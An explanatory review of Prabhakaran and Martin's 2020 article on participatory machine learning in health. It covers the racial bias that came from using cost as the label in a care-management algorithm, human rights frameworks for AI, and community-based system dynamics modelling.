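# Prabhakaran and Martin's 2020 article on participatory machine learning in health

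## The article and the health algorithm it starts from

"Participatory Machine Learning Using Community-Based System Dynamics" is a short article about how health care prediction software can come to discriminate and who should have a say before anyone builds it. Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Donald Martin Jr. wrote it for *Big Data, Technology, Artificial Intelligence and the Right to Health*, a special section in the December 2020 issue of the Health and Human Rights Journal (volume 22, number 2, pages 71 to 74). The editors placed it among five "viewpoints", next to pieces on the sale of health data and on digital surveillance during COVID-19. The journal serves human rights practitioners more than computer scientists, which may be why the article contains no mathematics.

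Prabhakaran was a research scientist at Google Research in San Francisco, and Martin was a technical program manager in Google's Trust and Safety division. They declared no competing interests and stated in a disclaimer at the end that the opinions are their own and not necessarily their employer's. The disclaimer matters a little because they advise companies on how to build products without committing Google to follow that advice.

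Prabhakaran and Martin argue that machine learning systems absorb past discrimination from their data, and that the people who design them rely on unexamined beliefs about how society works. These systems can then undermine people's rights to health and to freedom from discrimination. Prabhakaran and Martin want affected communities to take part from the start, when designers are still deciding what a system should predict. They propose doing this through community-based system dynamics (CBSD), a method in which people affected by a problem learn to map and simulate its causes together with modellers.

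### From a goal to a label

Machine learning (ML) is software that learns patterns from data and uses them to predict or decide. In the kind discussed here, developers supply many past cases. Each case pairs facts, such as a patient's age, diagnoses and prescriptions, with an answer called the label. The software searches for the combination of facts that best predicts the label.

A label has to be recorded data, and the goals people care about are seldom recorded directly. No hospital database has a column showing which patients most need help. Developers therefore choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Turning a broad goal into something a model can predict is called problem formulation.

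Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, drew on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. They illustrate the step with hiring: an employer wants "good" salespeople, cannot measure goodness, and settles for the applicants with the highest predicted sales. In their account, teams negotiate such choices as they go, rarely with explicit ethical considerations in mind. They also warn that developers usually test a model on data with the same kind of label used to train it. If the label misrepresents some group, the test data misrepresent that group in the same way, and the error does not show up in the performance measures.

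Prabhakaran and Martin's main example is an algorithm that helps American health systems fill places in care-management programmes. These programmes give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and better coordination. They are expensive, so places are scarce. Ideally a hospital would choose the patients the programme would help most, but its effect on each person is hard to estimate. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Developers then assume that these patients will also cost the most, so they use cost as a proxy for benefit.

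The article concentrates on the step from need to cost, which it attributes to a causal theory, a person's often unstated belief about what causes what in a problem. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues had already spelled out this theory in a 2020 workshop paper, *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*. The theory is that patients with more complex needs will have spent more on care in the past, whatever their background, and that nothing else relevant affects their spending.

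There were sensible reasons to use cost. Ziad Obermeyer, the physician and researcher whose team exposed the problem, said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost sums up a patient's needs in one number, is included in many datasets and requires no cleaning. The programmes also exist partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

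### Accurate for cost, biased for health

For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to a commercial algorithm's inputs, label and scores, along with records of what later happened to the patients. Outside researchers seldom get such access. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this class to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The study's data came from primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The main sample included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured.

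For each patient and year, the algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race. It produced a risk score that predicted the patient's total medical spending for the coming year. The hospital's system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For those above the 55th, it sent the primary-care doctor background information and a prompt to consider the programme.

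The researchers then asked whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally sick. In symbols, an unbiased score satisfies

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White],

where R is the score, H is a measure of the patient's actual health in the year the score refers to, and E is the average. The equation did not hold. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of about 26%. A count of conditions depends on doctors having diagnosed them, so the laboratory results and vital signs are a useful second check, and they pointed the same way. At equal scores Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, more anaemia and higher cholesterol. The gap in long-term blood sugar alone was of a size that earlier research associates with a 30% difference in mortality.

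When the researchers compared patients' costs instead of their health, the gap between Black and White patients almost vanished, so anyone who had checked the algorithm against its own label, cost, would have passed it. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Both findings can be true because spending reflects the care people receive, which is not always the care they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients, or $1,144 less when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. Black patients generate lower costs at a given level of illness, so when the algorithm correctly predicts the same spending for a Black patient and a White patient, the Black patient is, on average, sicker.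 A more accurate cost model would not help, because it would reproduce this gap more closely.

Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine why spending differed, but they reviewed the likely reasons. Even with insurance, poorer patients face obstacles to care such as distance, transport, child care and jobs they cannot leave. Race can also affect spending directly, through discrimination or distrust of the health system. The researchers gave particular weight to a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to White doctors.

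Black patients in the sample cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker, with 1.90 active chronic conditions each against 1.20. They cost less only at an equal level of illness. They also had more emergency visits and days in hospital, and fewer outpatient visits. Summaries of the study often omit the qualification about equal illness and state only that Black patients cost less. Martin and colleagues wrote that African Americans "end up spending less on health care", and the abstract of the original paper omits the qualification too.

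The scores followed the costs, with the average Black patient at the 52nd percentile of risk and the average White patient at the 50th. Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the records in the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. A reviewer who compared only selection rates by race might have concluded that the tool favoured Black patients. Prabhakaran and Martin write that the algorithm tended to mistake Black individuals for people who were not high-risk, but this is true only relative to how ill those individuals were.

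To measure the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%, the study's best-known result. The simulation ranks people by the conditions they turned out to have, which no algorithm can know in advance, so a realistic replacement would close only part of this gap.

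### Changing the label

A second set of experiments shows more clearly how much a realistic replacement would achieve. The researchers trained three new models on two thirds of their data and tested them on the remaining third. The models differed only in their label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. The table gives the results for the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

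| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the algorithm to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The new label was worse at finding expensive patients but almost as good at finding avoidable costs. Avoidable costs matter because care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, while it raises spending on things like primary care. Even a hospital that cared only about money had little reason to prefer total cost, since a label based on avoidable costs served that purpose better and also selected more Black patients.

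Obermeyer and colleagues called this kind of error "label choice bias". Members of the research team later explained in Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it* that it results from a gap between an algorithm's ideal target, here the need for care, and its actual target, here the cost of care.

The original paper did not name the algorithm's manufacturer. Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) identified it as Optum, a company in Minnesota. The researchers had contacted the company after finishing their analysis, and it repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients with commercial insurance. It found the same result, with Black patients having 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients at equal risk scores.

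The two sides then tried to reduce the bias by replacing the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and of cost. They kept the same patients, inputs (still without race) and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Because so little else changed, the result is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) reports a similar narrowing in newly fitted models.

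Nature reported that Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". Optum argued that the cost model was only one of several elements in choosing patients, and that the most important was the doctor's expertise. In the study, however, doctors corrected the algorithm only slightly. The hospital's enrolments accounted for 1.3% of the records, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level.

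On 25 October 2019, New York State's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, in a letter to either show that the product, Impact Pro, did not discriminate or stop using it. According to Government Technology, UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed the model to be "highly predictive of cost". This was correct, but the problem arose because the model predicted cost.

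The 84% figure comes from an experiment on the company's data, not from a change in hospitals. The paper described wider release as a goal for a future round of development. More than four years later, Obermeyer told the US Senate Finance Committee that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, 2024).

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that developers can fix biased labels without new statistical techniques if they understand the domain well enough to choose better labels. Prabhakaran and Martin, looking at the same case, wrote that the original choice reflected the understanding of a small group of product managers, business analysts and engineers. They argued that people with experience of the American health system could have flagged the mistake. However, Obermeyer pointed out in Healthcare Innovation's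 *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* (2021) that nobody, including patients, had caught it while the algorithm was in use.

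## Why the authors want affected communities involved, and what human rights add

Obermeyer was discussing software already in use. Patients who do not know what an algorithm predicts cannot object to it. Prabhakaran and Martin focus on an earlier stage, before developers have chosen the label the algorithm will predict.

Prabhakaran and Martin argue that social bias affects which data exist, how people collect them and how analysts interpret them. ML algorithms search those data for correlations, and most current ones cannot distinguish correlations produced by discrimination from those that reflect a dependable cause. For example, if patients in one district seldom see a specialist because none practises nearby, software trained on their records may predict that such patients rarely need one. In health care, the people harmed by this mistake are often those who were already getting less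 care.

The point is sound, but it does not explain why the cost algorithm failed, since the algorithm predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. The problem was the developers' beliefs about spending and need, and the rest of the argument is about such beliefs.

In their workshop paper, Martin and colleagues identified a second causal theory behind the product, in addition to the one linking need to spending. According to this second theory, special programmes for high-risk patients would lower costs across the system. The developers had to accept both theories before they could train a model. Martin and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people reason about causes from intuitive theories they bring to a problem, and they argue that experience and outlook shape those theories. In a company, a small group then turns such theories into a product through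 what Prabhakaran and Martin call "an opaque and iterative process", and people outside the group can't dispute a theory if nobody writes it down.

The people in this process often lack the expertise or first-hand experience to see where their theories fail. Someone with good insurance and a doctor nearby may find it obvious that sicker people spend more on care, but someone who has put off treatment because of distrust or a lack of transport knows that some illness goes untreated. Insurance claims don't record care that a person never received. This is the best reason to involve people with that experience in problem formulation, when their knowledge can still change the label.

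A health economist who studies unequal access could also have questioned the cost label, so the example does not show that the people involved must belong to the affected community. Prabhakaran and Martin themselves write of missing "subject-matter expertise or lived experiences". But affected people may know of causes that no economist has studied. They also have a moral claim to be heard because they live with the result, whether or not they know more.

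### Society as a complex adaptive system

Prabhakaran and Martin support the argument with a view of society as a complex adaptive system, which they take from *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020). Martin and colleagues observed that fairness researchers often urge developers to consider "social context" without agreeing on what it is. To define it, they drew on the sociologist Walter Buckley, who described society this way in 1968.

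Such a system is complex because its parts affect one another, directly or through long chains of effects, so nobody can predict the behaviour of the whole from the parts alone. It is adaptive because the parts reorganise themselves as their surroundings change. In an ant colony, one of the paper's examples, the ants build an elaborate nest although no ant has a plan of it. In such systems, small changes can have large effects, consequences may take months or years to appear, and effects feed back on their causes.

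The model has three kinds of elements. Agents are anything that acts, from a single person to a hospital or company. Precepts are the internal rules and beliefs that drive and constrain agents. Artifacts are the results of agents' actions, including laws, buildings, data and software, and they in turn influence precepts.

In the health case, hospital managers see a problem in the cost of their sickest patients. They have a theory about who those patients are and buy software that reflects it. The software steers extra care towards some people and away from others, which changes the spending recorded in next year's data. It is hard to say in which direction, because a patient who misses out has fewer appointments, which lowers recorded spending, but may later be hospitalised, which raises it. The figures from Obermeyer and colleagues do not show which effect is larger. A static set of past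 records would not reveal this feedback loop.

Martin and colleagues single out four precepts: perceived needs, perceived problems, causal theories, and goals with the strategies for reaching them. Causal theories matter most for their purpose because people base their strategies on them. In the paper's example, a job-seeker's theory about why there is no work may lead them to move to another city or enrol in a training programme. Similarly, those who fund and run a product use their causal theories to decide which variables matter, whom the product is for, and whether to use ML at all.

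No one can see the whole system, so every causal theory is incomplete. The authors compare each person's theories to "a small patch in the overall fabric" of society. A team should therefore bring together the theories of developers, customers and affected people, state them openly and improve them. The authors call this collaborative causal theory formation and propose CBSD as a way to do it.

This picture is plausible, but if every theory is incomplete, then the affected communities' theories are too, and a team has reason to test them as well as the developers'. Adding more theories also doesn't guarantee a better one, since people may share the same blind spot or contradict each other. Prabhakaran and Martin predict that wider participation "will likely lead to a more complete problem understanding", but they report no comparison between products designed with and without it.

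The authors also criticize the lack of diversity in product teams but consider it beyond the paper's scope. That is a pity, because hiring people who have struggled to get care would bring some of the missing experience into a company permanently.

Prabhakaran and Martin do not explain how a global company could work this way at scale, and they tell practitioners to expect "a painstaking journey". They also warn that a model that precisely describes a marginalised group's vulnerabilities could help someone exploit them.

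### Would participation have caught the mistake?

The authors made their central claim about the cost algorithm twice in 2020. In the workshop paper, dated April, Martin and colleagues wrote that if African American community members had taken part on equal terms, "it is likely this undesired outcome could have been averted". In the December article, Prabhakaran and Martin wrote that if diverse communities had taken part, "the developers could have flagged" the flaw in the assumption about spending.

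The article claims only that the error might be noticed, not that the harm would probably be prevented. The authors do not explain why they make this weaker claim.

Participants could plausibly have led the developers to notice the error. People can describe from their own lives the obstacles to care that Obermeyer and colleagues listed, and can say without statistics that people they know go without care they need. However, this testimony would not have shown how large the problem was. A sceptical developer could also have replied that Black patients cost more on average than White patients, which was true at the hospital in the study. Answering that objection requires data comparing equally ill patients.

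To avert the harm, the developers would also have had to take the warning seriously, find a better label in the data they had, and persuade customers to accept it. Obermeyer and colleagues later showed that better labels were available. It is less clear that the other two conditions would have been met, because the industry judged such tools by how well they predicted cost. Neither paper offers evidence that a company would have acted on the warning. The evidence therefore supports the December wording, although that wording gives a company less reason to pay for the work.

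### What rights add to fairness

The article begins and ends with human rights. The right to health is stated most fully in Article 12 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, which recognises everyone's right to "the highest attainable standard of physical and mental health". The standard guide to what this means is *General Comment No. 14* (2000), by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors how states apply the treaty. The Committee explained that people have a right to the facilities, services and conditions they need to reach the best health attainable, but not a right to be healthy, since no state can guarantee that.

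Prabhakaran and Martin expect a rights-based approach to ground fairness work in values that people accept across cultures, and to direct attention to "humans and the risks to their rights" rather than to machines and their biases. The article covers this in one short paragraph and doesn't argue for it, but *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) supplies the argument.

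Prabhakaran and colleagues start from the fact that researchers in Western institutions do most of the work on AI fairness, while companies deploy the systems worldwide. Researchers who never state their values risk imposing them on others. They see human rights as a promising alternative because moral traditions that disagree on much else can find their own reasons to support them. They point to support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, and to movements, such as those of indigenous peoples, that have claimed these rights for themselves.

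Prabhakaran and Martin also reviewed 138 papers and abstracts from the 2019 and 2020 meetings of FAT*, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. Only one research paper and two tutorials engaged with human rights scholarship. Twelve more papers used the phrase "human rights" without discussing it further. Chatham House, the London policy institute, has likewise described human rights as an overlooked baseline for governing AI.

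Prabhakaran and colleagues answer four objections to a human rights approach. The first two are that rights neglect collective goods and distributive justice, and that they neglect non-human life. The authors reply to both that respect for rights is necessary for ethical AI but not sufficient. The third objection is that morality varies between cultures. They reply that rights are a minimal response to threats that modern institutions pose everywhere, and that each society can build on them. The fourth is that rights are a tool of Western power. They concede that Western states have used rights that way, but add that anti-colonial movements used them too and that people from the Global South helped to build the institutions that enforce them.

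Distributive justice is the hardest of these for health algorithms. Under the right to health, a hospital may not discriminate when it allocates places in a care-management programme, but the right does not determine whether those places should go to the sickest patients, to those who would benefit most, or to those whose hospital stays the programme could prevent. Someone still has to choose among these goals, because each calls for training the algorithm on a different label.

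Prabhakaran and Martin say that a human rights approach would shift attention from machines to people. That shift is useful, but fairness research can make it without rights. Obermeyer and colleagues measured untreated illness and lost places in a care program without appealing to human rights law. Rights add more by helping to define discrimination and decide who must act on it.

In *General Comment No. 14*, the Committee defined discrimination as unequal treatment with "the intention or effect" of impairing equal enjoyment of the right to health. Under this definition, the cost algorithm could still be discriminatory even though it did not use race and nobody has shown that its makers meant harm. The Committee also warned that poor allocation of health resources "can lead to discrimination that may not be overt", which fits this case closely. States may realise much of the right to health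 gradually, as resources allow, but the duty not to discriminate applies immediately.

The Covenant does not bind every country. The United States, where the cost algorithm was used, signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it. It did ratify the 1965 convention against racial discrimination, which also recognises the right to health.

### Who owes what to whom

Human rights law requires states to respect, protect and fulfil the right to health. A state respects the right by not interfering with it, protects it by stopping others from interfering, and fulfils it through laws, budgets and services. The Committee wrote that states alone are ultimately accountable under the Covenant, though businesses and health professionals also have responsibilities. A state can violate the right by failing to regulate a company.

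The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) divide responsibilities in the same way. Under Principle 1, states must protect people against abuse by third parties, including companies. Under Principle 11, companies should respect rights, which means avoiding harm and dealing with any harm they are involved in.

Prabhakaran and Martin cite these principles to support their statement that businesses have a responsibility "to protect and respect human rights". This is a mistake, because the duty to protect belongs to states. Dickens (2020), writing on the sale of health data in the same issue, assigned that duty correctly, as did Prabhakaran and colleagues in 2022.

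The slip matters because it leaves out the regulator. Even a company that takes care over its own products cannot compel a competitor to do the same. When New York's regulators challenged UnitedHealth over the cost algorithm, they were doing a job that the principles assign to states. Prabhakaran and Martin discuss what companies could do but not what governments should require of them.

They also leave out the parts of these documents that would best support their argument. Under Principle 17, companies should start checking for human rights risks as early as possible in a new activity. Under Principle 18, the checks should include "meaningful consultation with potentially affected groups". The commentary advises companies to consult people directly, allowing for language and other barriers, before a new activity and again before major decisions, which plausibly include choosing a label.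 In *General Comment No. 14*, which the article does not cite, the Committee went further and counted "the participation of the population in all health-related decision-making" as an important aspect of the right to health.

Neither document fully supports the argument. The Committee was addressing states, chiefly about health policy and the organisation of services, so applying its words to a software company's choice of label requires a further argument. The United Nations principles do address companies, but they call only for consultation, and they allow a company to use independent experts where it cannot consult people directly. Prabhakaran and Martin want communities to "co-create solutions", which goes well beyond consultation.

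Human rights also add a right to remedy, which the article leaves out. Under Principle 22, a company that finds it has caused harm should help to put it right. Under Principle 25, states must give the people affected access to an effective remedy, such as compensation or an order to stop. Under Principle 29, companies should set up or join a complaints procedure that affected people can use directly. In the case of the cost algorithm, remedy would have meant looking for the patients who had already missed out, as well as correcting the score for future patients.

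The Guiding Principles create no new obligations in international law, and their commentary separates the responsibility to respect rights from legal liability, which national law decides. Catriona Gray, then a doctoral researcher at the University of Bath, described rights-based frameworks as a response to critics who saw voluntary AI ethics codes as "ethics-washing", a way to look responsible without changing anything. But a company can use the Guiding Principles in the same way unless a government turns them into law.

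### Rights impact assessments

One way to put rights into practice is an impact assessment, a structured check before a project begins of how it may affect people's rights. Carmel Williams, the journal's executive editor, published *A Health Rights Impact Assessment Guide for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2020) in the same issue as Prabhakaran and Martin's article. Williams adapted the guide from an earlier tool for aid-funded health projects in poor countries. Each of its 24 questions is tied to features of the right to health, such as participation, accountability and non-discrimination.

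Williams is mainly worried that a project may solve one problem while weakening the health system around it. An app that detects skin cancer does little for people who cannot get treatment. The questions therefore cover whether a project will draw staff away from essential services, who will pay for it after the pilot, and who will own the data. Question 7 is whether the developers have consulted the community on how acceptable and accessible the technology is. Williams intends this to bring people into design and monitoring as well.

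None of the 24 questions is about what the software predicts or whether that quantity is a good proxy for need. A hospital could answer all of them satisfactorily and still adopt the cost algorithm. Williams does say that each project will need its own adjustments, and a question about the label would be easy to add. The two proposals complement each other, since Prabhakaran and Martin examine the causal theory behind a product and largely ignore the budgets, staffing and data ownership that concern Williams.

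Both proposals are voluntary, but Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act will make a similar exercise compulsory for some organisations. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain banks and insurers will have to assess how a high-risk AI system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers systems listed in Annex III, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care. Article 27 does not apply to software that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a medical device.

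The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), an EU amending law published in July postponed the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Fazlioglu (2026), in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, writes that the amendments also give "greater allowances" for these assessments. The same law lets developers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the new provision does not require them to look for bias.

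As of December 2026, no European hospital has to carry out the AI Act's rights assessment. EU data protection law already requires organisations to carry out an impact assessment before processing health data on a large scale, and to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". That assessment covers only the risks to people's rights and freedoms that arise from the use of their data.

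Article 27 will not fully meet Prabhakaran and Martin's concern even when it applies, because it places the duty on the organisation that uses a system, shortly before first use. The developer of a commercial product has usually chosen the label long before then.

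## How community-based system dynamics works, and the health model one group built

Prabhakaran and Martin want teams to use community-based system dynamics (CBSD) before they choose a label. CBSD is a community version of system dynamics, a way of modelling problems whose effects feed back on their causes. The engineer Jay Forrester developed system dynamics in the 1950s to explain why inventories and orders in supply chains kept swinging up and down. Managers were causing the swings by ignoring the effects of their own earlier decisions. When Forrester later modelled cities, critics objected that the model reflected his team's beliefs and neglected those of city residents. According to Martin and colleagues, this criticism led modellers to start building models with other people.

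Hovmand (2014), in *Introduction to Community-Based System Dynamics*, uses commercial fishing as a simple example of the mistake the method is meant to expose. When fish become scarce, revenue falls, and owners expand their fleets to make up the loss. The extra boats catch the remaining fish faster, so revenue falls further. The owners' causal theory, that more boats bring in more money, leaves out this feedback.

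### From a graph to a simulation

A group begins by agreeing on a reference mode, a graph over time of the behaviour it wants to explain or change. The graph shows the current trend, the trend the group wants and the gap between them. In Martin and colleagues' simplified example of lending based on credit scores, a group could graph the scores, the number of borrowers, people's financial well-being or the lender's profits. The choice matters because modellers then include only what helps explain that graph. Martin and colleagues warn against picking a variable just because data on it exist, which is much the same mistake as choosing cost as a label because every hospital records it.

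The group then draws a causal loop diagram, in which arrows link each variable to those it affects. A plus sign on an arrow means the two variables move in the same direction if nothing else changes, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. In the lending example, more payments raise credit scores, higher scores bring more loans, and more borrowers make more payments. This is a reinforcing loop, which amplifies any change, so it can drive scores down as well as up. Defaults create a balancing loop, which counteracts change. More borrowers lead to more defaults, which lower scores and so reduce the number of loans. A loop is balancing if it contains an odd number of minus signs and reinforcing otherwise. Modellers also mark the arrows where an effect takes time to appear.

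The diagram can include variables nobody has measured, such as distrust. Martin and colleagues point out that omitting such a variable amounts to assuming it has no effect, which is probably the worst guess available.

To simulate the system, modellers turn the diagram into stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and flows are the rates that fill or drain it. The level of a stock S at time t is

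S(t) = S(0) + ∫₀ᵗ [inflow(u) − outflow(u)] du,

that is, the starting level plus everything that has flowed in, minus everything that has flowed out. For example, a clinic that starts with 300 untreated patients, gains 50 in a year and treats 40 ends the year with 310. Each flow needs its own equation. In the lending model, the number of people who pay off their loans each year is the number of borrowers, times the probability of repayment, divided by the average length of a loan. Where there are no data, modellers can use participants' estimates and vary them to see whether the results change.

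A computer then updates the stocks step by step, and the group tests policies by changing a number or adding a loop. Martin and colleagues simulated 20 years of lending and introduced one of two policies in year 10. The lender either halved the credit score it required or gave people with low scores longer to repay. Both policies raised profits by almost the same amount. But when the researchers divided borrowers into two groups, with repayment probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the lower threshold widened the gap in credit scores, because many more people in the second group defaulted and each default carried a large penalty. Longer loans raised scores in both groups. The borrowers were invented, so the result is weak evidence about real lending, but it shows how a policy can look harmless to someone who tracks only profit. After a test like this, the group revises the model and runs it again.

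Fairness researchers often use another kind of causal diagram, the directed acyclic graph, in which no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. Such a graph can't show a loop directly, but researchers can represent one by drawing a separate copy of each variable for each point in time. Statisticians have worked out when an acyclic graph lets them estimate the size of an effect from data. Causal loop diagrams lack this advantage, and each is only a hypothesis about what affects what.

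### Teaching people to model

Martin and colleagues say CBSD aims to teach communities to use system dynamics on their own. In an ordinary consultation, by contrast, experts define the problem, ask people about it and write up the answers. Hovmand's reasons for teaching communities are partly political. Forrester thought officials seldom reverse popular policies unless the public demands it, and Hovmand wants people who have built a model to understand its conclusions well enough to campaign for them.

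In *Understanding Social Determinants from the Ground Up*, Hovmand, Nelson and Carson say the expert should act as a guide or coach. They describe a project on childhood obesity in a low-income, mostly African American neighbourhood, where a local high school student designed a modelling exercise about corner shops. It produced a different explanation from the usual one, that the shops mattered because they sold unhealthy food. Younger children felt safe in the shops, but older ones were drawn into gangs there through fights and shoplifting, and fear of gangs kept residents from taking walks or using playgrounds. The researchers had not understood this part of the problem before the exercise.

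Hovmand and colleagues warn that simply adding up what participants say may reinforce a mistake. They also decline to claim that participation obviously produces better science than expert modelling.

### Four calls about health algorithms

The one health project that Prabhakaran and Martin report grew out of a conference that Data for Black Lives, a group of activists, organisers and engineers, held at MIT in January 2019. Google was the conference's lead sponsor and also sponsored a system dynamics workshop there. Martin told a Google colleague, Jean-Baptiste, in *Exploring System Dynamics, inclusive ML and societal impact* that community organisers had influenced the workshop's design. They persuaded him that the teachers should have experiences in common with the attendees, so about 15 people, including Google staff, trained in November 2018 and then planned and taught the workshop.

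About 70 people attended. Ten community facilitators led small groups in modelling the racial wealth gap in the United States, a topic not directly connected with health algorithms. *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues, 2020) describes the health model, which came later and involved far fewer people. Martin was one of the paper's four authors.

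Between September 2019 and January 2020, three organisers held four monthly video calls on racial bias in health algorithms. Eight other people took part, with two to six on each call, and only one of them attended all four. Each call lasted 90 minutes, so the effort that Prabhakaran and Martin accurately describe as "months-long" included six hours of calls.

The eight participants worked in education, environmental justice, youth development, government, public health and technology. Nobody recorded their race, so readers cannot tell how many belonged to the group whose experience the model was supposed to reflect. People recruited through a data science conference are also unlikely to be typical patients. By comparison, Keenan, Freeman and colleagues planned to keep the same 16 to 20 people throughout a British project on adolescent mental health and to pay them for their time (*A systemic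 approach to identifying sustainable community-based interventions*, 2025).

Hovmand and colleagues simulated the modelling process itself. In their simulation, projects that began with 50% or 60% of a representative group failed even with an expert modeller, while those that began with 70% or 80% succeeded. The result is theoretical, not a measured failure rate, because it follows from their assumption that low participation produces poor information and drives more people away. Still, it is a reason to worry about a project that started with a handful of people.

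The organisers also built most of the model. They prepared the first diagram, and between the monthly calls they met to write equations and choose starting values, drawing on what participants had said on the calls and on a discussion board. Martin told Jean-Baptiste that CBSD lets communities model their problems "without intermediaries", but in this group the three organisers acted as intermediaries. The group's small size allowed longer discussions than a large video call would have, and Kuhlberg and colleagues thought that more people might have made them shallower.

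### What the participants changed

The organisers first chose an algorithm's accuracy in detecting an illness as the reference mode, because news reports had framed the problem that way. During the first call, participants replaced it with the share of people developing the illness who receive effective treatment. Kuhlberg and colleagues use the question "Where are the people?" to sum up what was wrong with the early versions.

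This is the project's best evidence for participation. An accurate diagnosis does little for someone who cannot get treated, and a team that tracked only accuracy would miss the problem. The cost algorithm had a similar flaw: it predicted spending accurately but did not account for illness. In this project, a few people noticed the problem in one conversation, before anyone had built the simulation.

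In the finished model, people with the illness wait to be screened and then receive either a correct diagnosis or a false negative, a result that wrongly clears them. Those with a correct diagnosis may start treatment, depending on their insurance, the availability of care and their trust in medicine. Those with a false negative get sicker. Some return for a second opinion, especially if they trust medical care, but treatment is less likely to work when it starts late.

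Trust therefore affects almost every step. Successful treatment builds trust, which leads more people to seek screening and treatment, forming a reinforcing loop. More screening also produces more false negatives, and some of the people who receive them die, which reduces trust and forms a balancing loop.

After participants talked about historical trauma, the organisers modelled trust using two stocks rather than a single number that rises and falls. One stock holds memories of successful treatment, and the other holds memories of deaths that people blame on poor care. Trust depends partly on the share of good memories. Participants said from experience that bad events stay with people longer, so the organisers assumed that people remember good experiences for 5 years and deaths for 10.

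The group also agreed that the same history affects Black and White Americans differently. One example was the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Participants thought that the study would not lower White Americans' trust in their own doctors, even though White Americans may know about it just as well. In the model, Black Americans therefore started with less trust and more memories of deaths. They also had lower insurance coverage, less access to treatment and a less accurate algorithm.

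### Testing three policies

Kuhlberg and colleagues simulated 20 years and introduced each policy at the start of year 5. An outreach campaign that raised screening by 15% increased the share of Black Americans who received treatment by only about 2%. The campaign changed neither the algorithm nor access to treatment, so many of the extra people screened received false negatives. The resulting deaths offset most of the gain in trust. Trust rose by half a percentage point among Black Americans and not at all among White Americans.

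In the simulation, the algorithm appeared to work better for Black patients than for White patients, although it actually worked worse. A false negative counts against an algorithm only if the patient comes back and a doctor finds the illness, and in the model Black patients came back less often.

In a hypothetical example, an algorithm detects 70 of 100 sick Black patients, a true detection rate of 70%. Only 10 of the 30 it misses return, so its apparent rate is 70 out of 80, or 88%. It detects 80 of 100 sick White patients, a true rate of 80%, and 15 of the 20 it misses return, so its apparent rate is 80 out of 95, or 84%.

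This illusion affected another policy, under which developers kept collecting data at screenings to improve the algorithm until it seemed good enough. They judged it either by its average apparent performance across both groups or separately for each group, in which case they stopped collecting a group's data once the algorithm seemed to work well enough for that group. Both versions increased treatment, but the group-by-group version worked less well because developers stopped collecting data from Black patients too soon.

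Developers still have reason to check results by race. The average worked better here only because the lower apparent performance for White patients kept data collection going for everyone. A developer who re-examined a random sample of the people the algorithm had cleared in both groups would find the missing errors and could then set a separate target for each group.

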